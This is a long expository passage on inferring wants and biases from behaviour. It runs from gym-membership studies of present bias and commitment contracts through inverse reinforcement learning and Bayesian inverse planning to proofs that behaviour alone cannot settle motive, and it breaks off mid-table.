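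Members were also slow to leave. On average, a monthly member's contract ended 2.31 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187. Monthly members paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after 14 months.

These figures show how revealed preference can mislead. The monthly fee saves money only for someone who goes about twice a week or more. An economist who saw only the contracts and assumed that members knew their own habits would have concluded that they went at least that often.

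### Explanations without a self-control problem

DellaVigna and Malmendier considered nine explanations, several of which involve no weakness of will. A flat fee protects members from varying bills, but the sums are too small for a sensible person to pay much for that protection. Buying a pass meant filling in a short form, but members would have to value avoiding that nuisance at more than $70. Some people may enjoy being a member, but an annual contract should be at least as enjoyable, and annual members left sooner. Forgetfulness could explain late cancellations, but people who know they forget things should be wary of a contract that renews automatically, and about nine in ten chose it.

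Sales pressure is harder to dismiss, since the clubs earned more from monthly contracts than from passes. One health insurer had told its members that they could pay $6 a visit, but those who took the monthly contract paid an average of $10.31 a visit. Ignorance of the cheaper option therefore cannot fully explain why people chose the contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge that persuasive salespeople could still account for much of that choice.

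Persuasion does not explain why people overestimate how often they will go. The original evidence that they overestimate was thin. The researchers asked 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall to forecast their visits for the next month, and the average answer was 9.5. Members of the New England clubs went 4.17 times a month, but they were not the people surveyed. When the researchers asked the same 48 people to imagine that they expected to go five times a month, 30 preferred the ten-visit pass. That suggests the monthly contract appeals to people largely because they expect to go more often than that.

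### Present bias

The main explanation that DellaVigna and Malmendier favour combines overoptimism with present bias, the pull of immediate costs and benefits. Economists usually describe it with two numbers, β and δ. If u₀ is the benefit minus the cost felt today, u₁ the same for tomorrow, and so on, a person values a course of action today at

u₀ + β × (δ × u₁ + δ² × u₂ + δ³ × u₃ + …)

The factor δ discounts each further day of delay at a steady rate. The factor β, which is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann formula, applies once to everything in the future. When β = 1, there is no present bias.

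Suppose that β is 0.6, δ is 1, and a gym visit involves effort valued at −10 on the day and brings a health benefit valued at 15 later. For someone planning a visit for next week, both lie in the future, so the visit is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3. When the day comes, only the benefit is discounted, so the visit is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1 and the person stays home despite having planned to go.

What happens next depends on whether the person expected this. A sophisticated agent knows that β will still be 0.6 next week, while a naive agent expects it to be 1 from then on and so expects to follow the plan. Most people are probably somewhere in between.

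Both kinds of agent might buy a monthly contract that costs too much, the naive one because it expects to go often, and the sophisticated one perhaps because making each visit free on the day removes one reason to stay home. They differ more clearly when it is time to cancel. Suppose cancelling takes $15 worth of effort, each day of delay wastes $1 in fees, and β is 0.7. Cancelling today costs $15, while cancelling tomorrow seems to cost only 0.7 × (15 + 1) = $11.20. A naive member decides to cancel tomorrow, then repeats the calculation the next day and puts it off again. A sophisticated member realises that tomorrow will bring the same temptation, and prefers waiting only if the wait will last six days or less, because a seven-day wait seems to cost 0.7 × (15 + 7) = $15.40.

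DellaVigna and Malmendier did a fuller version of this calculation, in which the effort of cancelling varies from day to day. In their model, sophisticated members delayed cancelling for less than 15 days on average, even with a β of 0.5. Naive members with a β of 0.7 delayed about as long as real members, who took more than 60 days.

The close match does not establish that the members had trouble with self-control. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that people who expect to become more efficient at exercising and at paperwork would behave the same way. The clubs' records cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

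### The same attendance for different reasons

A new offer can sometimes distinguish between people whose attendance records are the same. The person above, who has a β of 0.6, stays home although a visit would bring a benefit of 15. Someone with no present bias who would get a benefit of only 9 also stays home. On the day, the visit is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1 to the first person and −10 + 9 = −1 to the second. Allowing for random errors does not separate them either. A Boltzmann model, which has a separate parameter also called β, gives each of them a 27% chance of going when that parameter is 1.

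The gym could now offer a contract that charges 5 for each missed visit. A present-biased person who signs will go, because they would lose 5 by staying home and only 1 by going. A week ahead, they value going at 3, so a sophisticated person signs. An unbiased person who signed would also go to avoid the charge, but would lose 1 by going, so they refuse. A naive person expects to go anyway and sees no need for the contract.

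| Person | Forecast | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased and sophisticated | Will stay home | Stays home | Signs and goes |
| Present-biased and naive | Will go | Stays home | Declines and stays home |
| Unbiased, with a benefit of 9 | Will stay home | Stays home | Refuses and stays home |

A program trained on attendance would make the same correct forecast for all three people until the gym introduced the contract. Responses to the contract reveal which person is sophisticated, and asking the other two to predict their own attendance tells them apart.

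### What people forecast and what they sign

Better evidence on forecasts has appeared since the mall survey. Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, paid people to go to the gym and asked them to predict how often they would go after the payments stopped. The predictions were much too high, which the researchers interpreted as partial naivety. They also reported that the payments had created a lasting habit that participants failed to foresee. *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"* later showed that the habit finding came from misreported estimates, and that the correct estimates showed no such habit.

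Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, ran an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Without payment, participants expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks and went 7.2 times. With $7 a visit, they expected to go 17.7 times and went 13.3 times. The payment raised their attendance by about as much as they had predicted, but from a much lower starting point.

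The experiment also offered commitment contracts, which let people restrict or penalise their own later choices. Participants could choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so it seems attractive only to someone who wants an extra incentive to go. It was chosen by 49% of participants. The share was 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

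Those numbers are weaker evidence of sophistication than they look. Carrera and colleagues also offered $80 on condition that the person went 11 times or fewer, and about three in ten took it. Roughly half of the people who chose a contract to go more also chose one to go less. Someone who wants to be pushed towards the gym has no reason to want a penalty for going, so some of the demand must have come from misjudging the offers or from a habit of saying yes to whatever an experimenter proposes.

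Errors of this sort do not cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. If only 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of picking the wrong option, 14% will choose it, and most of them will not have wanted it.

A refusal to sign the contract is also hard to interpret. Suppose a visit sometimes takes an effort of 20 instead of 10, because the person is ill or has a deadline. On those days the sophisticated person sensibly stays home and pays the charge of 5. The contract gains them 5 on an ordinary day, when they get a benefit of 15 for an effort of 10, and loses them 5 on a bad day, so it is not worth signing if more than half of all days are bad. Carrera and colleagues calculate that when effort levels are spread more evenly, people who estimate their own β at 0.8 or higher do not want such a contract once the effort exceeds the benefit on a fifth of days.

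The researchers showed some participants a graph of their past attendance and told them that people like them tended to be too optimistic. These participants then lowered their forecasts of their own attendance. In the simplest version of the theory, people who become more realistic about their future behaviour should want commitment contracts more. Demand for the contracts instead fell by eight percentage points, perhaps because participants now saw how likely they were to miss the target.

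Partly sophisticated people can also choose a commitment that is too weak. A person with a β of 0.6 who believes it is 0.65 expects the visit to be worth −0.25 on the day, so they think a charge of 0.5 for staying home will be enough. The visit is actually worth −1 on the day, so they stay home and pay the charge every time. *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings experiment in which something similar may have happened. Low-income customers set their own penalties for missing a deposit, and 55% defaulted and lost money.

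Commitments change behaviour. In *Commitment Lotteries Promote Physical Activity Among Overweight Adults*, people who signed up for weekly lottery deadlines were more likely than a control group to reach a goal of two gym visits a week. But people don't necessarily make effective commitments because they fear temptation. The laboratory study *Conquering the inner couch potato* found that people's decisions to commit fitted a wish to increase their motivation better than a wish to guard against weak willpower.

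Carrera and colleagues therefore used a second measure that does not depend on a yes-or-no choice. They asked what people would pay for a reward of a few dollars per visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they value it at $10, the other $2 must be what they would pay to be made to go more. On average, participants were willing to pay between $1.78 and $3.00 for each additional visit. Individual answers were noisy, but the errors could go in either direction, so they tend to average out. This measure also rose when participants learned about their own overoptimism, as the theory predicts.

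### When the rules change

The contract example illustrates the Lucas critique, a general argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists at the time often forecast the effects of a new policy from statistical patterns in past data. Lucas objected that those patterns depended on how people had responded to the old policy. When the policy changes, people reconsider their choices, and the patterns may no longer hold.

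Structural estimation is the usual response. The researcher writes down a model of what people want, what they believe and how they weigh the future, then searches for the parameter values that best reproduce their choices. To forecast the effect of a new rule, the researcher keeps those values fixed and works out what the same people would choose. Economists call a purely predictive model a reduced-form model.

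Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied so little that researchers could not use past records to predict the effect of lowering it. A team that included Rust estimated what Danish households wanted from their cars, then simulated the market under different taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Where a government has changed a tax many times, a reduced-form model may be enough to predict the effect of another change.

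The gym experiment shows how a structural model connects motives to data. Carrera and colleagues assume that the effort of a visit varies at random from day to day. Write b for the later health benefit, p for any payment, which also comes later, and β* for the β that people expect themselves to have. Then a person

- goes if the effort is less than β × (b + p),
- expects to go if it is less than β* × (b + p), and
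- wants to go, when planning ahead, if it is less than b + p.

Researchers cannot estimate β, the weight people give to later benefits, from attendance alone. Even if they vary the payments at random, halving β has the same effect on attendance as doubling the effort of every visit. People's forecasts of their own attendance show how β compares with β*, the value they believe β has. The amount they would pay to be made to go more often shows how far β* falls short of 1. Combining all three, the researchers estimated that β was 0.55, that people believed it was 0.84, and that the later benefit of a visit was $9.66, which people treated as worth about $5.30 on the day.

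They then used the model to predict attendance under the offer of $80 for reaching a target, which they had left out of the estimation. The prediction was accurate, which is better evidence for the model than a close fit to the data used to estimate it. The computation budgets inferred from chess games have not yet been tested this way. The gym test was still fairly easy, because the estimation and the prediction involved the same gym, the same four weeks and money as the incentive.

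### Why wants, beliefs and patience are hard to separate

Most records of behaviour come without forecasts or specially designed offers. Rawat and Rust's August 2026 review compares how dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning try to infer motives from such records. Dynamic discrete choice is a branch of structural estimation that deals with choices made repeatedly over time. The two fields developed separately but arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including a choice formula of the Boltzmann form.

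They interpret that formula differently. Computer scientists often treat the randomness as error, or as a deliberate mixing of actions. In dynamic discrete choice, the person always picks the best option, and the choice only looks random because the researcher cannot see everything that affects it, such as a headache that keeps a member at home. The same formula can describe someone who often makes mistakes or someone who never does.

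Both fields face the same identification problem. Suppose a person can be in ten situations and has two possible actions in each. A complete record of behaviour contains ten probabilities, one for each situation. A reward function has twenty unknown values, and the person's beliefs about where each action leads add many more. Without further assumptions, many combinations of rewards and beliefs will fit the record perfectly.

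The gym example already contains two of them, and others are easy to add. A third person has no present bias and would get the full benefit of 15, but believes there is only a 60% chance that exercise will do any good, so the visit is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1 to them. A fourth is impatient at a steady rate, with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.6 over the period before the benefit arrives, which also makes the visit worth −1. All four stay home, one because of a self-control problem, one because they have little to gain, one because they doubt that exercise works, and one because they care less about the future. Evidence that exercise works might get the third person to the gym, but it would not change what the others do, because they already believe it.

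The ambiguity also affects people who do go. Suppose one regular visitor values the effort at −10 and the resulting fitness at 15. Another values the visit itself at 5 and does not care about fitness. Both gain 5 from going and have identical attendance. If a pill made people fit without exercise, the first would stop going and the second would continue. Rawat and Rust show more generally that moving value between an action and the situation it leads to can leave behaviour unchanged in the old environment while changing the prediction for a new one.

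Researchers deal with this by assuming part of the answer. They may fix the value of one action in every situation, for instance by setting the reward for staying home to zero. They often take the discount rate as known and assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the future match what tends to happen. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a model can reproduce the recorded behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong motive and forecast. Rational expectations would be a poor assumption for gym members who expect to make 11.5 visits but make 7.2.

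Researchers can sometimes tell from the setting what people want. Professional tennis players want to win, so researchers who studied their serves could treat the reward as known and estimate the players' beliefs, much as chess allows researchers to study errors. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can also reveal their rewards, up to a constant, if their beliefs and discounting are known. Some forecasts are the same under every explanation that fits, so researchers can trust them without knowing which explanation is true. However, Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

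### Which choice should count

Even a correct estimate of β does not determine whether a present-biased person is better off going to the gym, because they want to go when they plan ahead but not on the day. Carrera and colleagues judge welfare by the plan, as economists commonly do, and treat the effect of β as a harm people do to themselves. By that standard, the commitment contracts hurt the people who chose them by an average of $7.91 to $18.69, depending on the target. Many missed the target and lost the $80, and others put off their visits and crammed them in near the end. Paying everyone per visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

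Someone who gives priority to the decision made on the day would accept all the estimates but reject the verdict. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that gives priority to neither the plan nor the decision on the day. It counts one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. With an effort of 10 and a β of 0.6, the person plans to go and does go if the later benefit is above about 16.7, and plans to stay home and does so if it is below 10. Between those values, for example at 15, the person plans to go but stays home, so the criterion does not rank the two options.

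Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to narrow such gaps by disregarding choices made when judgement is distorted, such as when someone misreads a price. But the analyst needs evidence of a distortion, and a person who feels tired after work and stays home has not obviously misread anything.

Other behavioural economists try to work out what a person would prefer if they had full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. Kleinberg et al. want machine-learning systems to infer a preference of this kind, the person's more deliberate choice. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden named this approach preference purification and argued that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, whose wishes a faulty psychology distorts. They saw no good evidence for such an agent. A cafeteria customer might pick cake when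 the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is, while knowing exactly what both contain and making no error of logic. Better reasoning would not tell the customer which one they really want, and they may have no underlying preference between the two.

The objection applies fully to the sophisticated gym member, who knows everything about the effort, the benefit and their own β, and still wants different things at different times. It applies less to the naive member. A forecast of 11.5 visits is false if the person makes 7.2, and a club could correct it before selling a contract without assuming anything about an inner rational agent. Of the two errors in the β-δ account, the mistaken forecast is therefore much safer to correct.

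*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses AI systems that learn what people want from their choices. It argues that preferences are not basic to human motivation, and that people construct them from reasons and values when they need to decide. A gym member may care about their health, their appearance and time with their children, but may never have settled how much of one is worth giving up for another. On this view, a missing or shifting preference can accurately reflect values that do not reduce to a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling how people weigh such values, or fail to, and allowing some pairs of options to remain unranked.

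That is harder than estimating β, and it gives up some of the precision that let Carrera and colleagues forecast the effect of a new contract. But it can account for the same motive favouring different choices on different days, which a fixed benefit leaves out. Suppose a member joined to keep up with their children. One Tuesday that is a reason to go, and the next, when the children are ill, it is a reason to stay home. An economist who had set the benefit of every visit at 15 would count staying home as a lapse.

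## A walker tempted by a donut shop: inferring wants and biases together

The researchers who studied gym members could separate wants from present bias because they had the members' forecasts and responses to unusual contracts as well as attendance records. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to separate the two from behaviour alone. Their method infers from a record of someone's actions which combinations of wants, beliefs and biases could have produced them.

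The paper's motivating example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program that predicted a cigarette every day would hardly ever be wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning with the usual Boltzmann assumption would predict just as well, but it would infer that this person values smoking above quitting. It can explain an occasional cigarette as a random error, but it has to treat daily smoking as evidence of a preference, and more days of data would only strengthen that inference.

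### Two walks to lunch

The main example takes place on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe but stops at a donut branch on the way. Her path is inefficient whichever food she prefers. If she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the other branch, which was closer to her starting point. Beth has similar tastes and starts from the same place, but she reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the branch where Alice stopped.

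Alice is a naive agent and Beth is a sophisticated one. Evans and colleagues model their present bias with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + k × d, where k sets the strength of the bias.

Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and lunch at the cafe is worth 19. The first branch is 5 steps from the start and the cafe is 8. The route to the cafe passes a corner that is 1 step from the second branch and 3 steps from the cafe. At the start, the cafe is worth 19/9 = 2.11 to Alice and the nearest donut 10/6 = 1.67, so she heads for the cafe. At the corner, the cafe is worth 19/4 = 4.75 and the donut 10/2 = 5, so she goes to the donut shop instead.

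Beth foresees this. She knows the direct route would end in a donut 6 steps away, worth only 10/7 = 1.43 to her at the start. A 10-step detour that avoids both branches would get her to the cafe, worth 19/11 = 1.73. That is also more than the 1.67 for the nearest donut, so she takes the detour.

The full model allows for random errors. Its choice formula is the Boltzmann one, with α in place of β and the expected utility EU as the value of each action:

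EU(a) = U(a) / (1 + k × d) + the expected EU of the next action, at delay d + 1

U(a) is the value of the action itself, and d is 0 for the action the walker is about to take. To work out EU, the walker has to predict her own next action, and the two types do this differently. A naive walker uses the choice formula with delay d + 1, as if she will still judge her options from her present distance. A sophisticated walker resets the delay to 0, because the next action will be immediate when she takes it. When Alice imagines herself at the corner, she compares 10/7 with 19/9 and expects to walk on. Beth compares 10/2 with 19/4 and expects to go in.

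### Working backwards from a path

These formulas predict a path from a complete description of a walker, whereas inverse planning infers the description from the path. Rawat and Rust note that cognitive scientists proposed inverse planning in 2009 as an account of how people understand one another's actions.

Evans and colleagues describe a walker by five things: the utility of each place, beliefs about which places are open, the discounting strength k, the noise level α, and a type. The type determines whether the walker discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. They consider a large set of possible walkers and apply Bayes' rule to each:

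P(walker | path) is proportional to P(path | walker) × P(walker)

P(walker) is how probable that description was before anyone saw the path. Evans and colleagues treated all values within fixed limits as equally probable. P(path | walker) is the product of the choice probabilities along the path. The program then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Alice must be one of three kinds of walker, all equally probable beforehand. The first is a naive walker who prefers the cafe and would take Alice's path 40% of the time. The second loves donuts but doesn't know that the nearer branch is open, and would also take the path 40% of the time. The third loves donuts but walks almost at random, and would take it 5% of the time. After seeing the path, the program gives the first two a probability of 47% each and the third 6%. It can't tell from one path whether Alice was tempted or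 didn't know the nearer branch was open. If she later walked past that branch's open door and repeated her route the next day, ignorance would become a much less likely explanation.

The same ambiguity appears in Beth's case if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. She might have set out for noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. If she thought the shop was open, she must like noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, the program can't tell from her path how much she likes them. It therefore has to infer her wants and beliefs together.

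### Two donuts and one cafe

Evans and colleagues then showed their program three walks by the same person, who went to the donut chain twice and to the cafe once, when they took Beth's detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, whereas simply counting visits would suggest that they prefer donuts. The probability rose when the researchers assumed from the start that very noisy behaviour was less likely.

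A version of the program that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. It could only explain the detour as random error, so its forecasts of the person's later choices were vague. The detour is informative because someone who likes donuts best has little reason to walk further to avoid them.

A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on what "prefers" means. Evans and colleagues compare the utilities of the two places before discounting, which favours the plan over the decision made at the shop door. Economists dispute that choice for the gym member, and no record of walks can settle it. Even someone who accepts it may not get an answer. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that unlimited observations of a person whose preferences are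 inconsistent over time can leave their rewards too ambiguous to determine what they would do without the inconsistency.

### How onlookers explained the walks

Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no real preferences to check the program's inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead compared its inferences with human judgements, reasoning that people are well practised at working out what others want in everyday settings.

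In the first experiment, 120 people each saw either Alice's or Beth's walk, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. They found it less plausible that the walker wanted variety, a long walk or a donut.

The second experiment included no earlier walks and no information about what the walker knew. Participants wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. The program and the participants had the same three leading explanations for each path, and both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over time inconsistency. The program did so because temptation explains Alice's path only within a narrow range of values. In the numerical example above, she would go straight to the nearer branch if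 the cafe were worth less than 15, and would resist the donut if it were worth more than 20. Ignorance of the nearer branch explains the path for many more combinations of tastes.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% said that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compared this with the program's 59%, but the match is weak evidence. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the answers are compatible with an even split. The 54% is also a share of people, whereas the program's 59% is a probability. If all 50 participants had thought the cafe 59% likely to be the favourite and answered accordingly, all 50 would have chosen it.

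Agreement with human observers is a doubtful standard. In the study of how language models judge people, observers inferred others' tastes by assuming that they had chosen sensibly, which is often false. Evans and colleagues also call for a better standard. One option is to test the method on artificial choosers, whose wants a researcher can set in advance.

### Choosers with known motives

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, took this approach with a variant of the dictator game in which the chooser picks one of two fixed ways to pay both players. Their Utility Bayesian Model describes an observer who starts with a probability distribution over how much the chooser values each player's payoff. After each choice, the observer shifts probability towards the valuations that made that choice likely.

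They first simulated 945 pairs of choosers and observers. After 24 choices, the observers' estimates of the choosers' altruism correlated with the true values at 0.89. The correlation was about 0.94 for the most consistent third of choosers and about 0.82 for the most erratic third.

The researchers then asked 83 people to predict the choices of four artificial characters. One maximised the two players' total payoff, one cared only about its own, one wanted to beat the other player, and one tried to lose points. The model's summed log score for the participants' predictions was 5,811, where lower is better. A version that never learned from the choices scored 10,684. Assigning a probability of 50% to each of the 160 predictions every participant made would score better, at about 9,200. Other models assumed that people sort others into a few types, such as selfish and competitive. The best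 of more than 15,000 such models scored about 8,470. However, the researchers scored every model on the same predictions they had used to fit it.

People therefore seem to judge motives by degree, at least when they can watch someone repeatedly. The test favoured the model in one respect, because the four characters never wavered and wanted only things that the model's formula could express.

Real choosers may want things that a formula leaves out. Suppose someone can take 5 points and leave 1 for the other player, or can give both players 3. A generous person may choose the equal split, and so may someone who cares nothing for the other player but dislikes inequality. A second choice would tell them apart: either both players get 3 points, or the chooser gets 3 and the other player gets 5. Only the generous person would give the other player 5. Stanley and colleagues warn that if a formula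 has no term for altruism, concern for others will show up as a dislike of inequality. The estimates may then be "stable but conceptually misleading".

To reduce this risk, they compared 526 formulas on the choices and predictions of 73 people who played against one another. The best formula had seven adjustable numbers. According to its estimates, choosers disliked being ahead of the other player more than being behind, but the people predicting their choices initially expected the opposite. If the estimates are right, onlookers make systematic mistakes about motives, which is another reason not to treat their judgement as the standard.

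### When a bias helps the observer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person's wants can be easier to infer than a rational person's. They too simulated people, since nobody can assign a bias to a volunteer or look up a volunteer's true reward function.

Chan and colleagues simulated people who plan with the Bellman equation, a standard formula in which the value of a situation depends on the best available action. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. The researchers created eight biases by altering parts of this equation. An optimist, for example, inflates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person ignores rewards beyond a certain number of steps.

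They placed these people in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions. They gave a program the person's exact bias and up to 30 of the person's actions, and it calculated the probability of each reward function. For seven of the eight biases, at least one strength of the bias made the true reward function easier to identify than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distortion of gains and losses based on prospect theory.

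Random errors help an observer infer how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A perfectly rational person always picks the better option, even if it is only slightly better. A Boltzmann-rational person picks it more reliably when the difference in value is larger, so an observer who knows β can work out that difference from how often the person picks each option.

A simulation of drivers merging into traffic shows how short-sightedness can help a program infer what a driver wants. The program had to identify the driver's reward function from four that differed in how much weight they gave to speed.

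| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The program learned practically nothing from the most far-sighted driver, since its result was close to the 25% probability that guessing would give each of the four candidates. That driver merged between the same two cars however much it cared about speed. The other drivers did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they drove off the road to overtake the car in front.

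Alice's lapse is informative in the same way. If she didn't discount and walked to the cafe, an observer would learn only that she values the cafe more than a donut. Because she gives in at the corner, an observer who knows that she is naive and that k is 1 can conclude that she values the cafe between 1.5 and 2 times as much as a donut.

### When the assumed bias is wrong

This advantage disappears if the observer assumes the wrong bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a program that assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise, whatever the person's real bias was. It sometimes did worse than a program that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. With 64 equally likely reward functions, the initial guess gives the true one a probability of about 1.6%, and the program that assumes Boltzmann noise can give it a lower probability after observing a short-sighted person.

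In one simulation, a short-sighted walker goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for it to consider when planning. A program that assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one.

Programs that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than programs that assumed Boltzmann noise, and so did programs that assumed a slightly different form of short-sightedness from the real one. But Chan and colleagues caution that observers need a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

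The false assumption sometimes shows in the results. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice on the road. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver sees everything, so it can explain driving over ice only by noise, impatience or a liking for ice. Even when allowed to adjust all three, it could not reproduce the driver's behaviour. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted model mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

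A model that allowed for inattention fitted much better. In a simulator based on real traffic scenes, it recovered the attentional biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. But Banerjee and colleagues had specified both the possible biases and what the drivers wanted. They have not yet validated the method on human behaviour.

### How accurate the human model has to be

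No model of a person will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case it can. For any task with continuous actions, such as turning a dial, and any record of behaviour, there is a possible person who acts almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong.

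Suppose an observer sees someone set a dial to 0.3742, and people with one unusual set of wants are extraordinarily fond of that exact setting but otherwise behave as the observer's model assumes. The setting is then strong evidence for the unusual wants, but an observer who doesn't know about the fondness will infer different wants. The model can still be almost perfectly accurate overall, because the range of favoured settings can be very narrow.

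Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, and they proved a more reassuring result for better-behaved ones:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model measures how far its action probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The number c is larger when the probability of an action responds more sharply to changes in the reward. The result requires a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward starts to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition.

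The researchers tested the idea on simulated biases and on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from the flights. The players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed a near-perfect pilot estimated the pad's position wrongly. As the researchers made the assumed pilot more like the real players, the estimates became steadily more accurate.

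These results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues. Treating a very short-sighted person as merely noisy is a large error, and the formula allows large errors to make the inference much worse.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice because it defines the model's error as the difference between the person's behaviour and what the model would predict with the true reward function. An observer who doesn't know that function can't calculate the error. The observer can measure how well the model fits after adjusting the reward function to match the behaviour, but the result may be very different. A Boltzmann model fits the daily smoker very well when its reward function is adjusted to value smoking over quitting. If the smoker actually values quitting more, the same model with the true reward function would predict that the smoker usually abstains.

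### Better forecasts of real people

Recent work has applied the approach to people whose reward functions nobody knows. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes people plan to the end. Their method allows for limited foresight that changes from moment to moment, for example when a car comes close. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the next action in new episodes.

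| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| With changing foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Adding limited foresight to the model made its forecasts much better, but a program that only imitated people's actions was better still. The imitator is therefore the best choice for predicting the next move in a familiar setting. The other two methods have the advantage of also estimating what people want, but it is less clear that adding the bias improved those estimates. The standard method and the new one inferred reward functions nearly as similar as those from repeated runs of one method, so limited foresight changed the account of how people plan much more than the account of what they want.

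The inferred foresight may reflect differences between individuals. On the crossing task, it varied less in more anxious people, with a correlation of −0.30 between anxiety and variability. But when the researchers controlled for people's scores, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and could have been due to chance.

### Choosing the candidates

Bayesian inverse planning can separate a want from a bias when the researcher has included the right bias among the candidates. Evans and colleagues included false beliefs, two kinds of time inconsistency and random noise. In a pilot study, they asked people to explain the walks in their own words, and common answers included a wish for variety and a fondness for long walks, neither of which was in the model. A researcher could add both, but each addition creates more possible explanations for the same path and makes them harder to tell apart.

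Another gap, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, is that earlier work, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. But someone who gave in to temptation one day, as Alice did, might learn from it and take Beth's detour the next. Researchers are also extending the approach to new kinds of behaviour. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), for example, applies models of bias to people who rate chatbot answers.

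Bayes' rule doesn't directly show when a candidate is missing, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose Alice went into the donut shop because she saw a friend at the counter. None of the three candidates accounts for a friend, but the program still assigns 47% to temptation, 47% to ignorance of the nearer branch and 6% to random walking. If the friend works there every weekday, Alice will go in every weekday. Once she has clearly noticed that the nearer branch is open, the program will assign a higher and higher probability to temptation.

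## A person whose every action is known: why perfect prediction does not settle motive

The donut-shop program could go wrong because it saw only a few walks, and because its list of explanations left out the friend at the counter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagined an observer with neither problem. This observer knows a person's entire policy, even for situations that never arise, and can consider every possible planner and every possible reward function. They proved that even this observer could not tell from behaviour alone what the person wants.

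More data about the person's actions would not help identify their motive, because the observer could already predict every new action. Anything that singles out one motive has to come from another source.

### One smoker, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation of a policy π as a pair (p, R). The planner p takes the reward function R and returns a policy, and the pair fits if

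p(R) = π

They call a pair that fits a decomposition of the policy. Suppose a person smokes at every opportunity. At least four decompositions fit.

| Explanation | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
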